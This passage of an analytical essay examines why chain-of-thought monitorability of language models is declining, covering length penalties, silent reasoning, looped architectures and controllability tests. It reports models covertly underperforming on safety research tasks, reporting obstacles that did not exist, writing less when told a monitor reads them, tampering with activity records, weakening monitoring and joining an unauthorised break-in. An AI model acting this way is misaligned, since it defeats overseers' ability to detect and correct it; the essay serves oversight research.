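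The basic score is the share of real cases the monitor detects multiplied by the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 90% of cheats and clears 95% of honest runs scores 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86. One that flips a coin scores 0.25. When a changed prompt might have influenced the answer, the researchers adjust the detection rate, because they can't tell which individual answers would have been the same without the change.

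Monitorability scores generally rose with the length of the reasoning. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Guan and colleagues found monitorability "generally quite low" when the reasoning was short or absent. Some of the clearest failures came from tasks where the model's tools were broken and it only had to claim falsely that it had finished. Telling that lie required no reasoning, so the model had no need to write anything about it.

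OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also followed o3 and an early version of GPT-5.1 Codex Max through reinforcement learning. Monitorability rose at first and then stayed mostly level, apart from a considerable drop halfway through the second run. The paper concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not materially reduce monitorability. This finding comes from two training runs on 2025 models, and OpenAI warned that much larger runs might turn out differently. The company has since reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

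The average also hides declines on some tests. In both runs, monitorability largely rose and fell with the number of reasoning tokens. On two sets of multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, o3 wrote less as training went on, and it became harder to tell whether it had used the hint. Following a hint takes little reasoning, so one would expect a model to drop this kind of text first. Monitorability also fell on a test of deliberate underperformance, but this may be a measurement error, because by then the model was hardly underperforming. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets and a correction for noisy cases like this.

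*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that gains like the early rise depend heavily on the training data. It links them to more concentrated output probabilities and more attention to the prompt, rather than to stronger reliance on the written reasoning.

### What length pressure hides

Guan and colleagues did not vary the length penalty, so their study can't show its effect. Lewis-Lim and colleagues varied it and tested whether a monitor reading only the reasoning could identify what had influenced an answer.

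In one test, the prompt revealed the user's opinions, and the model tended to adjust its advice to suit them. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even when its reasoning was 70% shorter. The shortest chains of thought still began by summarizing the user's views and connected the answer to them.

The other test used 150 medical exam questions, each with an added sentence that favoured a wrong answer, for example by claiming that most colleagues believed it. Most of the trained models lost 0.1 or less. But with L1's 512-token target, all three lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

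The shortened reasoning hid the influence in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the added sentence. The monitor classified the sentence as ignored in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often kept the sentence but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached on medical grounds, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". The share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%. A monitor that only searched for mentions of the colleagues would miss these cases.

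The drop in score depended more on how far training had shortened each model's reasoning from its original length than on the final length. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote more than Qwen3-8B did under ThinkPrune, yet it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. An overseer therefore can't set one minimum number of tokens that is safe for every model.

The 512-token target also lowered the models' MATH-500 scores by 20 to 24 percentage points, so few developers would want a general-purpose model trained that way. Kimi's penalty saved nearly as many tokens on the two Qwen models without that loss or the large drop in monitorability. For now, the demand for accuracy limits how hard developers can push for shorter reasoning. That limit would weaken if models became able to do more of the same work without writing it out.

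Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a model's reasoning in one case helps predict its answer in a similar case. The reasoning became less useful for this in 11 of 15 trained versions, mostly because the models' answers became less consistent. The original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others. After training with L1's target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes in 91% of its answers about patients in the diabetic range, about half of those about prediabetic patients and a quarter of those about patients with normal glucose. It still gave glucose as the main factor in its reasoning, so an overseer who read that reasoning would learn a rule that the model no longer reliably followed.

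Anwar and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rate their larger model's chains of thought from 0 to 4 for whether they contained all the reasoning behind the answer and whether a person could follow them. The combined score on GPQA Diamond fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 training steps and to 3.48 after 200. The fall is modest, and some of it may come from answers that were wrong because the larger model had skipped something.

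They then trained the shortened model to make its reasoning more informative about its output, without rewarding length. This recovered 56% of the lost score on GPQA Diamond and kept 80% of the token savings. If that result holds, much of the damage from shortening can be avoided. But an appendix table lists the retrained model's score as 3.47, no better than before retraining, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable and the size of the recovery is uncertain.

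Earlier experiments had mixed results. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), who predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on toy tasks. They also cite MacDermott and colleagues (2025), who found that penalizing word count had no consistent effect.

None of these experiments tested long projects in which a model pursues a hidden goal. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered using SHADE-Arena, but even models with 32 billion weights couldn't complete its tasks reliably. Their results probably apply better to simple motives, which a model can leave unstated, than to elaborate plans that it has to work out in writing.

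### Odd wording

Guan and colleagues, citing Schoen and colleagues, note that people had found odd grammar and strange tokens in chains of thought in 2025. The o3 passage with "disclaim disclaim vantage" is an example. One possible cause is pressure for brevity, which might shift a model from ordinary language towards a more compact code. Another is random drift during training. Repeating "disclaim" uses an extra token, so pressure for brevity can't easily explain that passage.

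Length pressure can change the language in other ways. In the experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, the penalty was based on word count, and models learned to game the reward by reasoning in Chinese. Written Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so the models may have been able to write more without raising the count. The reasoning was still readable, but only to a monitor that knew Chinese.

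Guan and colleagues at OpenAI also rewarded a model the size of o4-mini for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. The model mostly responded by writing much less. Later in training, the length of its reasoning stabilised but its monitorability kept falling, and some chains of thought consisted of single filler words such as "Weasel". The researchers think these words were probably not a secret code, though they couldn't rule that out.

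They argue that their scores already account for illegibility, because a monitor would do worse if strange wording hid something it needed. This holds for the monitors they used, but all were OpenAI models. They acknowledge that a monitor may use language similarly to a model from the same company, which could have inflated the scores of OpenAI's own models. A human reader might do much worse on the same text. Anwar and colleagues had a model judge whether an unaided person could follow the reasoning, but that model and the one it judged were both from OpenAI.

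### The price of the more readable model

A large model that reasons briefly can be as capable as a smaller one that reasons at length. OpenAI trained models with amounts of pretraining computation that varied by a factor of 100, gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning and tested each at several levels of reasoning effort. At a given level of capability, a smaller model that reasoned more was often much easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned less. A larger network does more computation for each token, so it can do more reasoning that doesn't appear in the text.

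OpenAI calls the cost of choosing the more readable model a "monitorability tax". Suppose a large model costs $20 per million output tokens and writes 500 reasoning tokens, while a smaller, more readable one costs $5 per million and needs 4,000 to do equally well. The reasoning then costs one cent with the large model and two cents with the small one. The small model would also have to write eight times as fast to finish at the same time, and OpenAI's comparison doesn't count this delay. In practice, the small model may not quite match the large one, so the developer may also give up a little capability.

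OpenAI trained each model in the series only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well. The capability tests covered mathematics, science and coding, subjects the models had also been trained on, so the smaller models might compare less well on unfamiliar work. But developers who are willing to pay for it have an option that requires no new technique.

A cheaper option is to ask the model about its answer afterwards, for example whether it used the hint or did anything "sketchy", and let the monitor read the reasoning the model writes before it replies. The developer pays for extra tokens only on the answers it checks. This follow-up improved monitorability most when the original reasoning was short, and most of the benefit came from the new reasoning rather than the reply. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

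## Are frontier models already relying less on written reasoning?

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study by Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low, Jakub Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI dated 10 November 2026, reports that some ordinary ways of improving a model also make it better at reasoning without text, while others make it better at controlling the text it writes. The study predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. Tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that this has already begun. Researchers disagree about the cause, and there is little evidence that cost or latency explains much of it.

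### Two measures and what raises them

The study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to Инк, a Russian business magazine. It tracks two proxies for monitorability. One is no-CoT capability, or how well a model performs without written reasoning. A model that does well on this needs the text less. The other is CoT controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning should contain. A model that can solve a genetics problem while keeping the word "chromosome" out of its chain of thought could in principle keep other things out too.

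Better pretraining raised no-CoT capability. The study measures the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i before seeing it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and raising those probabilities to 1/2 lowers its perplexity to 2. Lower perplexity plausibly goes with better silent reasoning because people often write down a result without the working. To predict "888" after "37 × 24 =", a model must either remember the product or compute it in its hidden states. Pretraining therefore teaches a model some silent reasoning, and a developer can't easily get better predictions without it.

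Some architectural changes also improved reasoning without text. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could instead increase controllability.

The November finding on reinforcement learning is surprising because an earlier study, published in March 2026 by researchers at OpenAI and three universities, found the opposite. In that study, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. The results may differ because the two studies looked at different kinds of training. A model rewarded only for correct answers gains nothing from controlling its style, whereas one trained on long tasks with detailed instructions might learn to control everything it writes, including its reasoning. The November finding is also only that reinforcement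 learning "can" increase controllability.

In the March study, most models were very bad at controlling their reasoning. For example, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and then used it four more times. The figures from The Decoder and Financial Express show that OpenAI's newer models are much better at controlling their reasoning.

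| Model | Reasoning that followed the instruction | Length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.2% | 10,000 characters |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.3% | 10,000 characters |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 750 to 1,250 tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 750 to 1,250 tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 750 to 1,250 tokens |

The first two rows are not comparable with the rest because the reasoning lengths differ. Ten thousand characters of English is roughly 2,500 tokens, and models control longer reasoning less well. But the last three rows use the same range of lengths, and the score rose 36-fold between GPT-5.5 and Astra.

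Jeffrey Wang and colleagues warn that both measures are imperfect proxies. A model that can answer without writing out its reasoning may still write it out by default, so a high no-CoT score doesn't show that written reasoning has decreased. A high controllability score shows that a model can follow an instruction about its reasoning, but not that it is inclined to hide anything. In some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were reportedly no better at evading monitors.

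### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card (the technical safety report that accompanies a model), quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chain of thought contains less evidence of its misbehaviour on OpenAI's standard tests. In December 2025, OpenAI had reported that, on tests of the same kind, monitorability stayed mostly level through reinforcement learning.

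In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says its concern about the model evading its monitors rests largely on adversarial tests, in which researchers push the model to do so. OpenAI has seen no sign of steganography, which means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text, and it infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. We would expect this if Astra still has to write out its reasoning on hard problems.

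OpenAI also reports that Astra is better behaved than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor catches it. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases. Astra would get half as many flags if it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor caught the same share, or if it misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught only 40. A fall in detection that large seems unlikely if the monitor can see the model's actions as well as its reasoning. Even so, a low number of flags is weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model writes fewer incriminating remarks.

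The next version continued the trend. According to its system card, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. Its results on most alignment tests were similar to its predecessor's, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

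### Better training or a different architecture?

Shortly before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model was a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the article also said OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible. Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Axios, says OpenAI disputes The Information's account. OpenAI accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but says it did not intend this.

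Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was "trending in a negative direction", but not because of changes in architecture. Tomek Korbak, who then worked at OpenAI, likewise attributed the decline to growing capability. *Astra is hard to monitor* questions whether capability can explain all of it.

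Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research welcomed the disclosure but thought it left the main questions open. Astra might have an adjustable number of loops, which OpenAI had set low and could easily raise. Greenblatt also asked whether Astra was a bigger jump in silent reasoning than the trend would predict, and whether the new design made it natural to add much more depth in future. The essay's guess is that Astra uses three or four loops, but OpenAI has not given a number.

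If looping is the main cause of the decline, developers can choose another design. If the cause is better pretraining, every developer that improves its models should expect the same decline.

Pachocki's figure also doesn't rule out a large increase in depth from Sol to Astra, because it compares Astra with GPT-4, a 2023 model, and not with Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor. For example, if Sol had three quarters of GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice GPT-4's, Astra would be about 2.7 times as deep as Sol.

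Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report changes like this. Its lead authors were Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who also publicly played down the architecture in September. OpenAI dismissed both of them and a colleague, Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that the three had warned before they were dismissed that OpenAI's models might become better at hiding their reasoning. It also says that an architectural change lets the models think for longer before each token. OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information and were not dismissed for raising safety concerns, but they dispute this. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, people who knew the design seem to have been more worried about it than their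 public statements suggested.

A third possible cause is that OpenAI trained its models to write reasoning that looks good. If a reward depends on what the chain of thought says, a model can learn to leave out whatever lowers its score. OpenAI aims never to grade the chain of thought during training, but found that it had accidentally done so for several models, including GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear reduction in their monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. GPT-5.5 was not affected, and the large rise in controllability came after it. The accidental grading therefore probably doesn't explain the rise, unless later models learned to leave things out of their reasoning by training on text from the affected models.

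### How much Astra can do silently

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) partly answers Greenblatt's question about the size of the jump. It was published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before their release. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技) gives the report's main figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

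AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. It measured difficulty by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the best model AISI had previously tested could solve only those that would take about six minutes.

This is a large jump, but it doesn't mean Astra does 40 minutes of a student's reasoning without writing it down. Competition problems tend to follow familiar patterns, and a model that has seen thousands of them may immediately recognise a method that a student has to search for. A network can also do many steps in parallel that a student does one after another. It is unknown how far the result carries over to planning a deception, which the model would have practised much less.

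Could extra depth alone account for it? Going from 6 minutes to 40 takes about 2.7 doublings. If the length of task doubled with every 1.3-fold increase in layers, as the essay on Astra reports for open models, Astra would need about

1.3^2.7 ≈ 2

times the depth of the earlier models, which Pachocki's statement allows. But that relationship is uncertain even for open models, AISI may not have used comparable tasks, and loops probably help less than extra layers. Architecture could therefore explain a good part of the jump in silent reasoning, but it would have to be unusually effective to explain all of it.

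The rise in controllability looks like a separate development. The November study links it to reinforcement learning and model-generated data, and the score had already risen almost tenfold in Sol, which came before the model that The Information described. So Pachocki and Greenblatt may both be partly right. Monitorability would probably have declined even without a change in architecture, but such a change could have made Astra's decline steeper.

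The public evidence can't show how much each cause contributed, because Astra differs from Sol in too many ways at once. OpenAI could find out more by training two smaller models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and comparing them at the same perplexity. If Astra can run with different numbers of loops, OpenAI could also publish the model's no-CoT score at each setting. Those scores would show how much hidden reasoning each extra loop adds, and whether anyone could increase that reasoning further without retraining the model.

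AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The report gives no figures for how often models do this in normal use, without being told to. In adversarial tests, recent models went undetected more often than earlier ones, though monitors still caught nearly all attempts that required the most complex actions.

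AISI had expected a decline. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, predicted that oversight would erode unless developers intervened, based on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and the team's own analysis. The December report finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

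### Google, Anthropic and open-weight models

There is less evidence from other companies. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind acknowledges its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions. If so, monitorability has declined at two or more leading developers. Google's models may share some design features with OpenAI's, but both companies certainly pursue better pretraining, so the report weakly supports the view that capability is the main cause.

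Most of the published figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 don't measure how much it relies on written reasoning. In one AISI test before its release, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Such remarks show that the models still write revealing things down, but they also show awareness that someone may be reading, which makes a clean chain of thought less reassuring. 凤凰网科技 gives no separate figures for how well either model does mathematics without writing out its reasoning.

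TRT Haber's *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip* reports a claim by Axios's unnamed sources that advanced models at Anthropic and OpenAI show less of their reasoning and sometimes give false explanations to persuade human overseers. Nobody outside the companies can check this claim, and the change it describes could be small or large.

The March study of controllability is the broadest comparison, with 13 models from several developers. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists five from OpenAI, three of Anthropic's Claude models, DeepSeek R1, and open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS families, among others. DeepSeek R1 scored lowest, at 0.1%. The Decoder reports a highest score of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Shivam gives about 15.4%. The two may be reporting different averages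 or lengths of reasoning. Either way, developers differed widely even before the recent rise, so we can't assume that OpenAI's trend applies to the others.

In April 2025, Anthropic tested whether models mention a hint they have used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The explanations may be more faithful than these percentages suggest, because a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them, as Zaman and Srivastava showed in 2026. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test counted as faithful by other measures. Using a hint also takes almost no reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about whether models can solve hard problems without text.

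Comparisons would be easier if developers used the same tests. OpenAI has released much of its test suite so that other companies can report their own results, and it has added scores for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to those models' system cards. AISI can test models from several companies, but it depends on the access they give it. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process the full chains of thought only with OpenAI's own models. AISI says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

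Anyone can run no-CoT tests on open-weight models and see how many layers they have and whether they loop. The evidence linking layer count to silent reasoning comes from these models, so it can't show whether the newest closed models follow the same pattern.

### Needing less text and leaving things out

A chain of thought can omit something because the model didn't need to write it down or because the model withheld it. An overseer sees the same gap in both cases. Training might teach a model to write down what it has been withholding, but asking a model to be more candid won't make it depend on written reasoning again if it no longer needs it.

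AISI's mathematics test measures only whether Astra needs written reasoning to solve a problem. The model has no reason to hide how it solves a competition problem, and the test forbids written working anyway. The result shows that a larger range of problems no longer requires written reasoning, but not that Astra has stopped writing on those problems when allowed to.

The clearest sign of withholding comes from a test in which the task stays the same. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, the model in some cases wrote substantially less, according to Financial Express. The problems were no easier, so a reduced need for written reasoning can't explain the difference. Reduced need may explain why the model was able to write less, since a model that needed every step would have started to make mistakes. The result doesn't prove that the model intended to deceive,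 because it might have learned to be brief whenever an instruction mentions a reader.

Another case is harder to classify. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes a report by OpenAI researchers who noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist when it worked on AI safety. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described as either capabilities research or safety research. Astra completed about 16% of the items on a hidden checklist under the capabilities description and about 10% under the safety description. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown no such gap.

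In most of the original sessions, Astra's chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it. Astra may have made the decision silently, which would take very few serial steps, or there may have been no decision. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence of strategy and suggested that the model finds such tasks suspicious but doesn't want to refuse openly. The reasoning sometimes contained a brief ethical doubt, which fits his explanation. Instructing Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. Whatever the cause, Astra did something its developers would want to know about and usually left no clear trace of it in the text.

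In other incidents, the models' written reasoning remained informative. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents reasoned transparently even as they tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and investigated OpenAI's agents, found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself. In AISI's simulated cyberattacks, Astra often wrote that it recognised the limits of its task, then went beyond them.

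More text doesn't always help the monitor, either. In an AISI test described by Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra and missed more when it could read the full chain of thought than when it saw only the actions. OpenAI's system card doesn't explain why. A plausible justification in the reasoning may have persuaded the monitor, or the two closely related models may share blind spots.

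How often a model writes that it might be in an evaluation also depends on the setting. Exame reports that OpenAI looked for such remarks from six models and found them in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes it examined from real coding work. These remarks are useful to an overseer, but their absence doesn't prove that a model suspects nothing. Mowshowitz thinks that Astra often recognises evaluations without mentioning them in writing.

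### How much of the change comes from cost?

The four influences in OpenAI's November study are pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data, none of which directly measures pressure to save tokens or time. Инк lists the wish to reduce computing costs among the causes of declining transparency, but its evidence is OpenAI's "monitorability tax", the extra cost of running a smaller, more readable model. That cost gives companies a motive to prefer the less readable model, but it doesn't show that the motive shaped Astra.

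Cost could still have contributed indirectly. Reinforcement learning may include a length penalty, and OpenAI advertised GPT-5.6 on its use of fewer tokens. A developer that penalises length to save money can get less informative text as a side effect, so this is compatible with OpenAI's statement that it didn't aim for less visible reasoning. Anwar and colleagues deliberately produced this effect in GPT-OSS-120B, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues did the same in smaller models. Those experiments show that length pressure can lower monitorability, but not how much pressure OpenAI applied to Astra.

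The link between cost and the reported change in architecture is even less direct. Looping makes a reply cheaper only if the model writes fewer tokens or replaces a larger network. A developer might choose it to get better performance from the same hardware, which would be an economic reason, but a different one from wanting to spend less on written reasoning.

Better pretraining is probably the cause least driven by the cost of text. Developers would want models that predict more accurately even if output tokens were free, and those models would still get better at answering without written reasoning. The jump from six minutes to 40 in AISI's test could therefore have happened without pressure from token prices or impatient users.

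A fall in the number of tokens can't settle the matter, because the missing text could be padding, steps that Astra now does silently, or remarks it has learned to leave out. To tell these apart, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the penalty, then compare their monitorability and their ability to answer without text. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company already evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, so it may be able to make at least part of this comparison. Until someone publishes one, we won't know how much of the decline comes from cost or latency. The causes that OpenAI has identified would operate even if neither contributed.

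## What keeps reasoning in text, and how long is that expected to last?

According to Understanding AI, GPT-6 Astra can often answer easier problems directly but still needs a chain of thought for harder ones. Some of the forces that keep reasoning in text are technical and would operate even if nobody cared about oversight. Others depend on companies' choices and look weaker, because a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with its competitors. Forecasters in 2025 and early 2026 mostly expected text reasoning to end around 2027 or 2028, though they were not all predicting the same event.

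### What text offers that layers don't

A model can do only a limited number of dependent steps per token, but each token it writes lets it do more, so it can reason for as long as a problem requires. Suppose a problem needs a million matrix multiplications, each using the result of the one before. A 64-layer transformer does about 256 of these in a row per token, so it needs about 3,900 tokens. To do the same work before writing anything, it would have to loop through all its layers about 3,900 times. Huginn, the most heavily looped of the models described earlier, reaches 64. A model that reasons in text can also write more when a problem turns out to be hard, so its designers don't have to decide the length in advance.

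This is the best technical argument that text will last, but it is weaker than it seems. Solving hard problems requires carrying results from one forward pass to the next, and hidden states could do that as well as words. The argument also covers only work that is too long for a single pass, and that category is shrinking, as Astra's results on mathematics without written working show. There is still good reason to expect models to keep writing something on the hardest problems, but much less reason to expect their text to include a decision to deceive, which may take very few steps.

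Pretraining also helps keep reasoning in text. Models learn from text that contains many examples of people working through problems step by step, and no comparable collection of hidden states exists. A model therefore begins reinforcement learning already able to reason in words, whereas Coconut had to learn its hidden steps from written ones. Customers also mostly want text or code, so a model that reasoned in concepts very different from human ones would have to translate its results.

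A sceptic might find it odd if words, which people developed for talking to each other, were the best medium for a network that computes with thousands of numbers at a time. They may not be the best, but they do help to correct errors. Suppose a model carries the number 740 in its hidden states and small inaccuracies shift it to something like 740.3. Over hundreds of hidden steps, such shifts could add up. Writing the token "740" removes the inaccuracy, much as copying a digital recording doesn't add noise. (If the model writes 750 by mistake, of course, the text preserves the error perfectly.)

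People cite human thinking on both sides of this question, though it isn't strong evidence about transformers. Some people report having no inner monologue, and Langland-Hassan and colleagues found in 2015 that impaired inner speech was not associated with worse attention or planning, though they studied only 11 patients. But most people use paper for long calculations.

Developers also use written reasoning to diagnose errors. If a model gets a problem wrong, its chain of thought may show whether it misread the question, chose a bad method or made an arithmetic mistake, and each calls for different training. Some safety methods also depend on text. OpenAI trains models on written reasoning about its safety rules, and Anthropic's misuse filters scan a model's text as the model writes it. Unlike most benefits of oversight, these benefits go directly to the developer, which pays for the tokens.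 But a developer might get much of the same value from text that contains only the main steps.

### What hidden reasoning would have to offer

The most persuasive argument for a transition is that recurrent models, which feed hidden states back into themselves, become more practical as reinforcement learning takes up more of developers' computation. This feedback slows pretraining much more than it slows reinforcement learning. Pretraining once took about 100 times as much computation as later training, but xAI's announcement of Grok 4 in 2025 seemed to imply that the two took equal amounts for that model. A recurrent model could also, in principle, do everything a text-based one can and use hidden steps wherever they work better.

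Models that reason in long hidden chains are hard to train because learning signals become unstable when they travel back through many recurrent steps, a problem researchers have known about since at least 1994. If each step multiplies the signal by 0.9, only about 0.5% of it remains after 50 steps (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). If each step multiplies it by 1.1, it grows 117-fold. In both cases, it is hard for the model to learn that something it stored at step 1 was useful at step 50. Several methods reduce the problem, but nobody has published a large model that reasons in long hidden chains with their help.

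Training time also limits how deep a model can be. Developers rarely let a training run last more than about six months, because newer chips and methods would overtake it. If each update to the weights takes ten seconds, six months allows about 1.6 million updates. If extra depth doubles the time per update, it allows only half as many. Developers can compensate by using more text in each update, but beyond a certain point this helps very little. This limit applies only to runs so large that adding more chips no longer shortens each update.

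In an informal 2025 survey of people working on technical AI safety, the median guess was that hidden reasoning would be ten times as efficient as text by the time of human-level AI, though answers varied enormously. Measured gains so far are much smaller. Looping and hidden-state feedback have brought modest improvements, and Ramji and colleagues' private symbols saved only slightly more tokens than stepwise internalization, which uses no such symbols.

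On this evidence, a developer gives up little by keeping text. Modest looping is the one change that already seems worthwhile, and it keeps the chain of thought while reducing how much of it the model needs. Loops are also easier to add than layers, because developers can increase their number after most of the training is done. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a looped transformer is therefore much more likely than an ordinary one to reach 10,000 hidden serial operations. It is unclear whether hundreds of loops would be useful, and the larger published models have used fewer loops than the small ones.

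Text could also become less important as memory. Agents that work for days keep written notes, which an overseer can read. If a model instead stored what it learned by updating its own weights, or passed hidden states to other agents, its conclusions could build up over weeks without appearing in any document. Each answer might still come with a readable chain of thought, and the depth limit would still apply between one written token and the next, but an overseer would no longer see all the earlier conclusions the model was using.

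### What readable reasoning is worth to a company

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows most clearly how useful written reasoning is. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the break-in, according to METR's investigation, as reported in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Records of the agents' actions can show which systems they entered, but are a poor guide to their goals. Understanding AI notes that much of what the public knows about the incident comes from the agents' chains of thought. It adds that the most promising alternative, studying a network's internal workings, has not yet produced many practical ways to supervise a model.

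A company that couldn't explain an attack like this would find it harder to fix the cause or reassure customers, so it has selfish reasons to keep the reasoning text readable. But readable reasoning did not stop the attack. It mainly helped the investigation, and a company may discount a benefit that appears only after something has gone wrong.

OpenAI has relied on written reasoning more openly than most developers. In *An Alien Mind*, a September essay, Pachocki (2026) says that the company hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to protect it from pressure to look acceptable, and secondarily to prevent rivals from copying it. The idea was that a model rewarded only for outcomes has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning.

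Pachocki now describes OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring as "progressively diminishing". Two of his reasons match the company's later study: models control their reasoning better, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing. His other reason is that reasoning has become hard to separate from communication, because agents that work with people, tools and other agents mix their reasoning with their messages. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which puts the reasoning under the pressure OpenAI tried to keep away from it. This would happen even if generating text cost nothing and architectures never changed.

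He writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he does not say in the essay how far monitorability would have to fall first. OpenAI has some reason to keep the promise. Pachocki and his co-authors on the November study call monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, the arguments it makes for why a model is safe to train or use. If monitorability failed, OpenAI would have to replace part of those arguments. But OpenAI also judges whether the arguments still hold, and it is preparing for the possibility that they won't. A job advertisement quoted in *How concerned should we be* lists "preparing for potential losses of Chain-of-Thought monitorability" among the duties.

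The industry's shared position is similarly cautious. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, published a brief on chain-of-thought monitoring in January 2026 with four recommendations:

- Develop and publish tests of monitorability, and report the results when releasing a model.
- All else equal, don't train chains of thought to look nice.
- All else equal, prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, until researchers can get similar insight from a model's internals.
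- Use monitorability scores when choosing algorithms, data and architectures.

The Forum also declines to recommend that companies publish raw chains of thought, because public attention might push them to tidy up the text. Under the last recommendation, a developer might, for example, reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. That recommendation applies only "all else equal", and the brief does not cover what to do if the change makes the model much more capable. It also states that other considerations may override several of its recommendations.

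### Why one company can't easily hold out

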